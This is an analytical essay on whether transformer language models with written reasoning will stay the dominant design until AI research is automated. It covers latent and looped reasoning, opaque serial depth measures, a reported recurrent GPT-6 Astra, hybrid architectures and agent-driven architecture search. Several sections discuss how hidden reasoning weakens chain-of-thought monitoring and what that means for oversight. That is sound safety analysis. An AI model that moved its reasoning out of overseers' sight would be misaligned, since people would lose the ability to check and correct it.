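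The comparison isn't perfect, because the models split text into tokens differently and OpenAI tested them on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of the measurement. But Bengio and colleagues also thought that the gains of 2025 had come largely without bigger training runs. Capability can evidently rise a lot when a company adds an invention to the existing design. Companies have good reason to do this where they can, because they keep all the old model's knowledge and can compare the new version directly with the old one.

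The continuity claim has five specific parts, so it could be disproved even if people still called the winning system a language model. All five remained true when reasoning models arrived. If a company adopted latent reasoning, the part about written reasoning would fail. If it found that it could skip pretraining on text without losing anything, the loose claim would fail too.

Absorption is therefore good evidence for the loose claim and rather poor evidence for the strict one. A design that absorbs every useful invention is hard to replace, but after absorbing enough of them it may no longer have the features people study today. The record is also somewhat biased, because inventions that fitted language models reached frontier scale quickly, while nobody may yet have paid for a large enough test of those that didn't.

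### How likely is the present design to survive?

A simple model combines these arguments. Suppose that each year there is a chance *p* that a breakthrough replaces the present design, and that automation is *T* years away. If the years are independent, the chance that the present design lasts until then is (1 − *p*)^*T*.

| Chance of a replacement each year | Automation in 1.5 years | Automation in 5 years |
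|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 77% |
| 10% | 85% | 59% |
| 25% | 65% | 24% |

In late 2026, several forecasters expected a wait of about 1.5 years, until mid-2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028. A wait of five years is more plausible if judgement will take much longer to automate than coding. A forecaster who considered the two waits equally likely, and put *p* at 10%, would give the present design a 72% chance of lasting until research is automated.

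History allows only a rough estimate of *p*. No design has replaced the transformer at the frontier in the nine years since its invention. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has rarely or never happened, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, then divides the first by the second. That gives 1/11, or about 9% a year. If we count from 2012, when deep learning took off, there has been one replacement, when transformers displaced recurrent networks, and the estimate is 2/16, or about 13% a year.

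These figures suit the loose claim better than the strict one, which fails if any of its five parts fails. If each part independently had a 5% chance of failing each year, the strict claim would have a 23% chance of failing each year, which is close to the bottom row of the table.

In the model, a breakthrough replaces the present design immediately, but linear attention took years just to reach a large model. If a new design takes two years to mature, any design that replaces the present one by mid-2028 must have existed by mid-2026. With automation five years away, only breakthroughs in the next three years would mature in time, which at *p* = 10% raises the present design's chance of survival from 59% to 73%.

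That improvement assumes that nobody has made the breakthrough already. Some known design may already be partway through its two years, and if there is a 20% chance of this, the 73% falls back to 58%. For automation in 1.5 years, the same 20% would give the present design an 80% chance of lasting, below the 85% in the table.

AI might also speed up the search for a replacement, including the search for new network architectures. If each year brought two years' worth of searching, the present design's chance of lasting 1.5 years at *p* = 10% would fall from 85% to 73%, and its chance of lasting five years would fall from 59% to 35%. But AI speeds up work on the present design as well. If everything went twice as fast, automation would arrive in 2.5 years instead of five, after the same amount of searching, and the design's chance of lasting until then would still be 59%.

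So AI favours the present design only if it helps researchers improve that design more than it helps them invent a new one. The doubling in METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned progress on well-specified tasks, which agents do best, and improving a known design involves more of these tasks than inventing a new one. Researchers would also still have to wait for free chips to run large tests of a new design, however quickly agents wrote the code. Both points favour the present design for now, but that could change if agents became good at choosing research directions, because they could then run huge numbers of small experiments on designs that people had never had time to try.

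A deliberate slowdown would give rival designs more time to replace the present one. Mowshowitz thinks companies or governments may limit the pace of frontier development, which would delay the automation of research. If the limits applied only to the largest training runs, researchers could keep looking for new designs in small experiments. If the yearly chance of replacement is *p* = 10%, each extra year would cut the present design's chance of survival by a tenth.

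## Does reasoning in hidden states already break with the present design?

The prediction that AI systems will keep writing out their reasoning as text is the part of the continuity claim most in doubt in late 2026. On 1 September, a news report said that OpenAI had built its GPT-6 Astra model to do more of its reasoning in hidden states, the lists of numbers that a network passes from one layer to the next. OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied this. If the report is right, whether the design disproves the strict claim depends on which of three techniques OpenAI used and how extensively.

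### Why text is a bottleneck

Each time a transformer generates a token, it reduces a hidden state of several thousand numbers to a word or piece of a word, and only that token goes back to the first layer.

Attention preserves some of what would otherwise be lost, because each layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier tokens. But *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that information inside the network can only move up through the layers or forward to later tokens, never back down. If a model with 100 layers works out an intermediate total in layer 90, only the last ten layers can use it, for this token or any later one. If the calculation needs 30 more layers, the model has to write the total as text and read it back in at the first layer.

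Writing is also an inefficient way to reason. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, point out that a model uses nearly the same computation for every token in a chain of thought, even though most tokens only keep the sentences fluent and a few require difficult planning. Picking a token also commits the model to one option when its hidden state could have kept several open.

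One big advantage of text is that pretraining supplies an enormous number of examples of people reasoning in writing. Nobody has a comparable collection of reasoning in hidden states. Astral Codex Ten gives this as the reason developers can't yet let a model run silently until it has solved the whole problem.

### Feeding the last hidden state back in

The most direct way round the bottleneck is to skip the token. Hao and colleagues called their method Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A Coconut model switches between two modes. If *h*ₜ is the last layer's hidden state at step *t*, the input to the next step is

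- in text mode, the list of numbers that stands for the token the model has just picked
- in latent mode, *h*ₜ itself

The model still reasons one step at a time, but in latent mode each step receives the whole hidden state of the step before.

To teach this to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the team started with ordinary written solutions. It replaced the first written step with one or two latent steps, then the first two written steps, and so on until no written reasoning was left. The table compares Coconut with three other ways of training GPT-2.

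| Training method | School mathematics (GSM8k) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Same stages, with a blank filler token in place of each hidden state | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Coconut scored 97% on logic puzzles, but the filler tokens did almost as well, so nearly all of that gain must have come from the gradual training and not from the hidden states. The hidden states did help on mathematics, where Coconut beat the filler tokens by ten points, though written reasoning was still better. The gradual training was essential there too. A model that went straight to the final stage got 14.4%, which is worse than answering without any reasoning.

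Coconut is also slow to train, because a solution with *n* latent steps takes *n* + 1 passes, one after another.

By October 2026 researchers had built agents that reason this way. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. They added a small network, with about 10 million weights in the 4-billion-weight model, that converts the last hidden state into input for the first layer. The agent reasons in hidden states and switches to text to run a search or Python code. On 11 benchmarks it scored 10.4% higher on average than the agents it was compared with, and it used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens.

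Reinforcement learning was hard to apply to reasoning in hidden states because it raises or lowers the probability of the tokens a model picked. A hidden state isn't picked from a list, so it has no such probability. Zou and colleagues recorded the hidden states from each attempt and adjusted only the probabilities of the text tokens around them.

The conversion needed no new pretraining, so a company could try it on a model it already has. The latent steps also remained partly readable, since the team could match each one to the nearest token and get rough notes. But the training had pulled each hidden state towards the token it replaced, and a developer who dropped this constraint to get better results might lose the readability.

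### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer repeats some of its layers before it writes each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built one called Huginn. Its first layers turn the text into a list of numbers, *e*. A middle block of layers, *R*, then runs repeatedly, and the final layers turn the result into a token. The update rule for the middle block is

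*s*ᵢ = *R*(*e*, *s*ᵢ₋₁)

where *s*ᵢ is the hidden state after *i* loops and *s*₀ is a set of random numbers. The block receives *e* again on every loop because the process would be unstable if the input came in only at the start.

Astral Codex Ten gives a small example. Take a transformer with four layers and run the middle two three times. Each token then goes through the layers in the order

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4

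which gives a serial depth of 1 + (2 × 3) + 1 = 8 layers, although the network stores only four. Huginn has two opening layers, four in the loop and two closing ones. With 32 loops, its eight stored layers do the work of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132.

During training, Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of loops, averaging 32, so that users could later choose more loops for harder problems. Scores on school mathematics kept rising with extra loops after scores on simpler science questions had levelled off.

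A looped model restarts its loop for every token. Apart from the usual attention lookups, nothing carries over from one token's loops to the next, so the model still needs a chain of thought for any problem that needs more loops than one token gets.

| Model | Date | Weights | Loops | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | February 2025 | 3.5 billion | 32 on average | Improves with more loops, up to the computation of a 50-billion-weight model |
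| Ouro | October 2025 | 1.4 and 2.6 billion | 4 | Matches ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion weights on most benchmarks |
| Loopie | July 2026 | 6 and 20 billion | 2 | The larger model beats an ordinary 30-billion-weight model given the same training time |

Ouro, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, mainly saves memory. As Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!*, four loops through 2.6 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion. A fair comparison is therefore with a model of about ten billion weights. Ouro scored 90.9% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 83.2% for the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, but the two models were trained on different data.

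Zhu and colleagues also found that looped and ordinary models stored the same amount of knowledge, about two bits per weight. But the looped models were much better at combining facts, for instance to answer a question that requires several facts in sequence. This is encouraging for research, which depends a lot on combining what people already know.

Loopie is the best test so far of whether loops are worth using. Gao and colleagues took an ordinary 48-layer model, halved the number of layers and ran each one twice. Storing fewer layers freed memory on the chips, so they could process more text at a time and work faster. The team used the time saved to train a slightly larger model, with 27 layers that each run twice. In a training run of 800 billion tokens, Loopie was behind the ordinary model at first but overtook it after about 600 billion. It also did better than ordinary models at four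 smaller sizes.

The two models had the same training time, but Loopie did about 42% more arithmetic per token. The result therefore shows that looping can be worthwhile on today's chips, but not that repeating a layer uses each calculation better than adding a new one.

### Why large models have used few loops

The number of loops in these models has fallen over time, from 32 to four to two, and the largest model uses the fewest. The main reason is that the computing power needed for training rises in proportion to the number of loops. A developer who goes from one loop to four could instead use the extra computing power for more layers, wider layers or more text. Gao and colleagues found that the advantage of looping over adding layers was greatest at two loops and shrank quickly after that.

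The makers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026, came to a similar conclusion. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that they run its 22 layers twice. Further passes brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops but cut the number to four because the model's errors kept jumping.

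Loops also make a model slower to run, and memory use grows with the number of loops because attention has to store a separate set of numbers for each one, as *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains. This would affect research agents more than most systems, because they work with very long histories. On a fixed compute budget, a model that uses more compute per token can also write fewer tokens. There is some best balance between more loops per token and a longer chain of thought, and Astral Codex Ten supposes that OpenAI found it at two to four loops.

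Reinforcement learning is less of a barrier than it first seemed. Zhu and colleagues got no clear gain from using it on Ouro, partly because Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens, while fast text-generation software is designed to run the same computation for every token. Loopie always runs each layer twice, and Gao and colleagues trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics.

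Nobody has published a test of many loops in a frontier model, so the best number at that scale could be higher. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) presents a recipe for training with more loops, but its largest model has only about 1.7 billion weights.

### Carrying a hidden state through a whole task

The third technique lets a hidden state build up for as long as the model works. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), the model generates text as usual but also passes its hidden state from each token to the next, so it can keep what it worked out beyond the word it wrote. If a 100-layer model of this kind wrote 10,000 tokens, a single chain of hidden reasoning could in principle run through a million layers.

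This is the kind of recurrence that AI 2027 forecast for March 2027. The scenario's team expected inefficient training to hold it back until then. *Full-bandwidth transformer* describes a way to train such a model on all positions at once, and the model needs no extra passes through its layers for each token it writes. The paper also lists five related designs from 2026, three of which send a hidden state from a late middle layer to an early middle layer of the next token. Training these models is therefore becoming more efficient roughly on the scenario's schedule, though there is no public sign that any frontier model works this way.

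A system could even save hidden states in a memory that lasts across tasks. The hidden reasoning behind a single stored item could then go back months.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

The news outlet The Information published the report of 1 September. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development said that the model used recurrent depth, another name for looping. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post from the following day, adds that The Information compared the technique to Geiping and colleagues' and said OpenAI was limiting its use so that the chain of thought would stay legible.

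A few hours later, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. When Hashim's outlet, Transformer, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to that statement.

Pachocki's statement limits how deep Astra can be, but doesn't establish whether that depth comes from more layers or from running the same layers repeatedly. GPT-4's number of layers is not public, but if it was 120, Astra could have 240 ordinary layers, 120 layers that run twice or 60 that run four times, and the statement would be true in each case. *How concerned should we be* guesses three or four loops. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, but notes that the statement would also fit a model with extra ordinary layers. He attributes most of Astra's ability to better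 training methods and data.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the number of loops may be adjustable. An ordinary transformer's depth is fixed once it is built, but a looped one might run much deeper with little or no further training, as Huginn can. A low depth today would then be weak evidence of what the same model could do with more loops. Whether Astra's depth can be raised this way depends on how many loops OpenAI used in training, which the company has not disclosed.

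OpenAI published Astra's system card, its report on the model's abilities and risks, on 3 September. According to Redwood Research, the card showed that Astra's chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models. Greater depth could be part of the explanation, but Redwood considers the cause unclear. Raschka points out that looping doesn't suppress written reasoning by itself. It adds computation before each token, as making the model bigger would, and either change could reduce how much the model needs to write.

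Pachocki had also said that reading models' reasoning was becoming less reliable for reasons that had nothing to do with architecture. A likely one is that models keep getting better at solving problems without writing anything down. Gould, Ward and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in *Think Fast*, using the length of task a model can do with no chain of thought. *How concerned should we be* reports their estimate that 1.3 times as many layers doubles that length. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply it by about six, since

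2^(log 2 / log 1.3) ≈ 6.2

The researchers were not very confident in the figure of 1.3, and repeated layers probably help less than new ones. Still, doubling a model's depth could noticeably change what it can do without writing out its reasoning.

### How to measure hidden reasoning

Counting layers is a crude way to compare designs, because people disagree about what a layer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read.

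To calculate it, they break the network down into simple operations that take at most two numbers each. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers, for example, takes two steps, because the network can add two pairs at once and then add the results. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps. They then mark the readable points, such as the tokens, and find the longest path from one to the next.

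For Google's Gemma 3 models, the result ranges from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits, since there might be a shorter way to do the same computation. The length of the text hardly affects the total for an ordinary transformer, and each doubling adds only 20 steps for the largest Gemma.

Other designs behave very differently. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the size of the hidden state and *C* the number of latent reasoning steps. Each formula gives the growth rate without constant factors.

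| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
| Latent chain of thought, as in Coconut | *C* × *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Lasting memory made of hidden states | no limit set by *L*, *T* or *D* |

The result depends heavily on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to judgement. Redwood Research proposed a stricter rule, which Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) set out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Under this rule, a model's output counts as readable only if it consists of tokens that got their meaning from pretraining on material people can understand, such as text, code or images. This excludes hidden states and any new tokens that a model develops for its own use.

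For a standard transformer, Redwood's measure comes to roughly

number of layers × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Running all its layers three times would make that 25,800, and 1,000 latent steps in the manner of Coconut would make it 8.6 million. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that.

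A company can work out this number before it trains a model, which makes it useful for deciding what to build. But the measure ignores what training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the measured depth would stay the same. The measure also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of some long but trivial calculations, and Redwood regards this as a flaw in the definition.

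In 2023 the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed a limit on depth. An AI system counts as relying mainly on text if, while producing an answer, it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without putting the information into words that at least some people can understand. Roger counted about 400 operations for one pass through GPT-3, so the limit allows about 250 passes.

Roger's operations are much larger than Redwood's. GPT-3 has 96 layers, a hidden state of 12,288 numbers and room for 2,048 tokens. Redwood's formula therefore gives it a depth of about 8,100, which is about 20 times Roger's figure. Roger's limit would be about two million on Redwood's scale, and Astra is almost certainly far below it. Even if GPT-4 was twice as deep as GPT-3, a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would need only about 1,600 of Roger's operations per token, or 1.6% of his limit.

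Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, thinks limits of this kind are far too loose. He had asked experts on circuit complexity, the branch of mathematics behind these measures, and they agreed that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. He wrote that a limit in the hundreds is "a fake bound". *How concerned should we be* takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models perform far more than a few hundred operations between tokens.

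The puzzle about one-way streets shows why he may be right. A scaffold that checks one junction after another might need 1,000 steps on a map with 1,000 junctions. A network with enough room to work in parallel could first note every pair of junctions that one street connects, then combine these into every route of up to two streets, then four, then eight. Ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 streets, enough for the whole map. Gai and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can't solve every such puzzle, but their proof is about maps of unlimited size. On maps of any realistic size, a hundred layers might be plenty.

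### Which part of the continuity claim does Astra touch?

If the report is right, Astra bears mainly on the prediction that models will reason in written text. A practical test is whether the system could still do its research without a chain of thought. Astra still writes one, and Raschka describes it as an ordinary reasoning model in this respect. An agent that works on an experiment for a day has to carry its plans, results and revisions across many thousands of tokens, and a few loops between tokens would not change that. On the public evidence, this part of the claim still holds.

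The design also remains a transformer. A looped transformer uses the same attention and kinds of layer, and a model that runs 60 layers twice is closer to an ordinary 120-layer transformer than to any rival architecture. Nothing in the report suggests that pretraining or the scaffold would change, or that the weights would no longer stay fixed in use, so the loose claim is unaffected.

Irving's objection matters more for safety than for this judgement. It implies that a shallow model may be able to do a good deal of reasoning without writing it out, but this is already true of ordinary transformers, so it wouldn't make Astra a new kind of system. A real change of design would be obvious on Redwood's scale, because a hidden state that builds up over a whole task would take the depth from the tens of thousands into the millions or beyond, and any sensible limit would fall in between. Models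 with dozens of loops would be harder to classify. With 32 loops, the 100-layer example reaches a depth of about 275,000, and people could reasonably disagree about whether such a model still reasons mainly in text.

The Astra report should still lower confidence in the strict claim somewhat. Before September 2026, researchers at Meta, ByteDance and elsewhere had published results on hidden recurrence only for models far smaller than those at the frontier. If OpenAI did use it, a leading laboratory has found it worthwhile at frontier scale and can now add more loops, or try carrying hidden states between tokens, whenever the results look good enough. OpenAI says it wants to keep its models' reasoning readable, so how long this part of the claim holds may depend as much on that policy, and on whether competitors share it, as on which methods work best.

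## Could another architecture replace the transformer first, perhaps one found by language models?

If OpenAI did add loops to GPT-6 Astra, it kept the transformer and only changed how often some layers run. Other developers have begun to replace attention, the transformer's defining part. In Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models of 2026, about three quarters of the layers don't use ordinary attention. Language-model agents have also started to look for new designs, so the systems that the continuity claim is about could find the transformer's successor themselves.

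### Why long texts are expensive

Each attention layer compares every token in a text with all the earlier ones, so a text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons. That is half a million for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. Computation in the rest of the network grows only in proportion to the text's length, so attention is a small share of the total in a short chat but can be most of it in a long project.

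The model also has to store numbers for every earlier token so that later tokens can attend to it. Tencent's Hy3-preview, which uses ordinary attention in all 80 layers, stores 320 KiB per token, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. At the model's maximum length of 262,144 tokens, a single conversation takes up 80 GiB.

If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, better programming can't stop the computation needed for ordinary attention from growing with the square of the text's length. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof of this by Duman Keles and colleagues. A design that needs much less computation on long texts therefore has to compute something different from ordinary attention, and may lose some ability as a result.

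### Layers with a memory of fixed size

In an attention layer, each token produces a key, which works like a label, a value, which holds the content, and a query, which describes what the token is looking for. All three are lists of numbers. Ordinary attention keeps every key and value, while linear attention adds them into a single grid of numbers, *S*. The simplest version is

- writing: *S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ
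- reading: outputₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

where *k*ₜ, *v*ₜ and *q*ₜ are the key, value and query of token *t*, and *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ is the grid made by multiplying every number in the value by every number in the key. If the lists have 128 numbers each, *S* has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, however long the text is. But a grid of that size can keep at most 128 keys fully separate, and beyond that the entries start to blur together.

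Newer versions use the space better. Gated DeltaNet looks up what the grid already returns for a key and writes only a correction, and a learned gate lets old entries fade. State-space models such as Mamba-2 grew out of control theory, but they also update a fixed-size memory with each token. The 2024 paper that introduced Mamba-2 showed that the two families are closely related.

All these designs are weak at exact recall. An agent may need one setting from a log file that it read 300,000 tokens ago, and a fixed-size memory may not have kept it. Perhaps for this reason, models without ordinary attention have stayed fairly small. For example, xLSTM 7B, a recurrent network from 2025, has seven billion weights.

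### Hybrids have reached the largest open models

Hybrid models use fixed-size memory in most layers and keep attention in the rest. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* explains that the attention layers can still access individual tokens, while the other layers handle most of the text more efficiently. The table compares three hybrids with two models that use attention in every layer.

| Model | Date (2026) | Weights | Fixed-memory layers | Attention layers | Stored per token |
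|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | June | 550 billion | 48 | 12 | 12 KiB |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July | 2.8 trillion | 69 | 24 | 27 KiB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | August | 320 billion | 34 | 11 | 12 KiB |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | November | 770 billion | 0 | 78 | 93 KiB |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | November | about 750 billion | 0 | 78 | 93 KiB |

Kimi K3 is the best evidence that a hybrid can do research work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model scored 36.6 on PostTrainBench, where agents fine-tune small language models. Claude Fable 5 scored 41.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.6. On MLS-Bench-Lite, another set of machine-learning research tasks, K3 scored 48.3, Fable 5 scored 49.9 and Sol scored 46.2. K3 did much worse on the hard command-line problems that Li, Zhou and colleagues used, at least partly because it kept leaving out half of an edit command, which probably has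 little to do with its attention layers.

These scores show that a model can come close to the frontier with most of its attention replaced. They don't establish that the hybrid design made K3 better, because models also differ in data, size and training, and as Raschka points out, crediting a result to the layer mix requires a controlled comparison.

Hybrids haven't become the standard, though. Sparse attention cuts the same cost by having each token attend to only a selection of the earlier ones, and both Hy4 and GLM-5.4 use it. GLM-5.4 also runs its 28 middle layers twice, which makes it a large open example of looping. Some developers use sparse attention within a hybrid. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes how Moonshot, in November, replaced K3's 24 remaining attention layers with sparse ones that select up to 2,048 tokens at a time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish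 the mix of layers in their best models, so any of them could already be selling a hybrid.

### Filling in text instead of writing it in order

Diffusion language models change how text is produced. An ordinary model writes from left to right and runs the whole network for each token. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks, guesses all of them at once, keeps the most probable guesses and guesses the rest again. If it fills 500 blanks in 50 rounds, it runs the network a tenth as many times, though each run has to process the whole row. The model learns by filling in blanks in ordinary text.

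LLaDA, an early large diffusion language model from 2025, had eight billion weights. Its successor reached 100 billion later that year, partly by starting from an ordinary language model that its developers had already trained. Google also demonstrated an experimental diffusion version of Gemini. None of the open models that Raschka's gallery lists for the second half of 2026 generates text mainly by diffusion.

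The computing power needed for training is one likely reason. By one estimate, diffusion models need 16 times as much of it in pretraining to match an ordinary model, a figure that *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) re-examines. But diffusion models can keep learning from the same text over more passes, which could become a considerable advantage if companies run out of new human text before they run out of chips.

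### Would a language model on such a network still satisfy the claim?

The loose claim would hold for every design so far, since all of these models learn from text and can run in a scaffold. Diffusion models usually pass the transformer test as well, because the network that fills in the blanks is normally a transformer. They fit the prediction about written reasoning less clearly, because a diffusion model could settle on its answer in an early round and fill in the reasoning around it later. The finished text might then look like a chain of thought even though the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

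Hybrids are harder to classify. Under the rules of Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a network is a transformer if attention layers, including linear attention, do most of the combining of information between tokens. Kimi K3 would qualify, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes it as a transformer. Nemotron 3 Ultra might not, because most of its layers are Mamba-2 layers, even though Mamba-2 is closely related to linear attention. The rule isn't much use for judging a forecast if it classifies two such similar models differently.

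A better rule is modeled on the one for pretraining in the first section. The transformer part of the claim holds if the system could not do its research without layers that attend to individual earlier tokens. By this rule, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra probably still count as transformers, but a network that relied only on fixed-size memory would not.

This may also be the least important of the strict claim's five parts for safety. Researchers who study attention directly would have to redo some of their work for a network without it. But such a model could still write out its reasoning, have fixed weights and act through a scaffold that logs every command.

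### BDH-CQ and the distance to research

In August 2026 the startup Pathway published a model that departs from the present design in several ways. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski et al., 2026) tests it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

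BDH-CQ reads the example pairs one at a time and updates a memory *S* after each. It then works on the new grid in its hidden state *H*, without writing anything down:

*H*ᵣ₊₁ = *F*(*H*ᵣ, *S*)

After a set number of rounds, the model turns *H* into an answer. Its weights don't change while it does this. Users can choose how much hidden reasoning it does on each puzzle, and its score rose from 21% at the lowest setting to 29.5% at the highest.

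The 29.5% score means the model solved 118 of 400 puzzles, with two attempts allowed at each. It has only 150 million weights and takes about 0.85 seconds per puzzle on one chip, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, scored 34.2% on its low setting, at about 11 times the cost even after a price cut. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, reproduced the BDH-CQ result.

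The cost comparison favours BDH-CQ, because Pathway trained it on puzzles of this kind, while Luna is a general model that can also write code and answer questions. Many other models score far higher. BDH-CQ also fails in ways that would matter in research. In tests by Engdahl and colleagues, it was nearly perfect at sorting up to five coloured bars by length but got only 1 of 24 answers right with eight. It could learn to move a pattern to a marked spot, but it never did so while also swapping two of the pattern's colours in the same puzzle.

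BDH-CQ isn't currently a language model, so even the loose claim would be false if it were the first to automate AI research. It can't read a paper, write a program or use a tool, and Kimi K3 has almost 19,000 times as many weights. But the underlying design can handle text, and Pathway plans a full language model based on it. Engdahl and colleagues mention early pretraining experiments, with up to 600 billion weights, in which performance improved with size much as it does for transformers. They give no results, however, and the exact update rules are secret.

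A language model of this kind would also satisfy the loose claim. It might count as a transformer under Manifold's rules because its layers use linear attention, though Pathway calls the design "post-transformer". The most important change would be the hidden reasoning, which would be much deeper than a few loops between written tokens.

### The wager on attention

In 2022 the machine-learning researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle made a public bet called "Is Attention All You Need?", after the paper that introduced the transformer. Under the terms, reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, Frankle wins if "a Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art in most benchmarked natural language processing tasks on 1 January 2027. Otherwise, Rush wins.

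With less than a month to go, Frankle is very likely to win. No attention-free model is near the top of the main benchmarks, and the strongest open hybrids keep some attention. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) put the chance at 98%, though there were only 19 of them. Manifold's market stood at 64%. Such a large gap more likely comes from uncertainty about what "Transformer-like" means, or from a market price that few people have bothered to correct, than from disagreement about which models are best.

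One trader on Manifold gave up betting against transformers because he had come to expect that researchers would mostly stop looking for new architectures and work on reinforcement learning instead. That would help explain why the transformer has lasted, but it is weak evidence that nothing better exists. Sam Altman has said he would bet on a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded it.

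### Agents that design linear attention

Language models could make that search much cheaper. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 to look for better forms of linear attention. One agent proposes a design and writes its code, a second trains and tests it, and a third interprets the results. The system also has notes on about 100 papers and a record of its earlier experiments.

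ASI-Arch began with very small models and tested the better designs at larger sizes:

| Stage | Size of model | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million weights | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention |
| First check | 340 million weights | about 150 | 105 beat the best existing designs in the comparison |
| Final check | 1.3 billion weights | 5 | The best beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points on average |

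Mamba2, which people designed, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points in the same final comparison. The whole project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $60,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

The 0.97-point gain is less impressive than the comparison with Mamba2's 0.34 suggests. Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet here, mostly because of a 6.6-point drop on one set of yes-or-no questions. If one test can move the average that much, differences of under a point may be partly luck. The five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used at least 40% more memory. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, so some of the new designs' advantage may come from extra computation.

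The agents mostly recombined existing ideas. Another language model traced 51.7% of the components in all 1,773 designs to the research papers, 38.2% to the system's own experiments and 10.1% to original thinking. Among the best 105 designs, the share from original thinking was 6.6%. Xu and colleagues consider this sensible in a specialised field, and human researchers also build mainly on earlier work. But a search like this is much more likely to produce a better hybrid layer than a design as different from attention as attention was from recurrent networks.

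A newer search needed far fewer experiments. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as dynamical systems and adaptive filtering. The agents shared 80 turns, in which they trained and tested 63 designs with 150 million weights each. A scheduling rule gave more turns to agents whose recent ideas had worked, but still gave the others some.

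Their best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to an existing linear-attention layer called GDN2. The new memory holds general context and the old one answers specific queries. One agent proposed the extra memory and others refined it. One agent's version updated the old memory first, which improved text prediction but hurt recall. Another agent noticed this and reversed the order, which produced the winning design.

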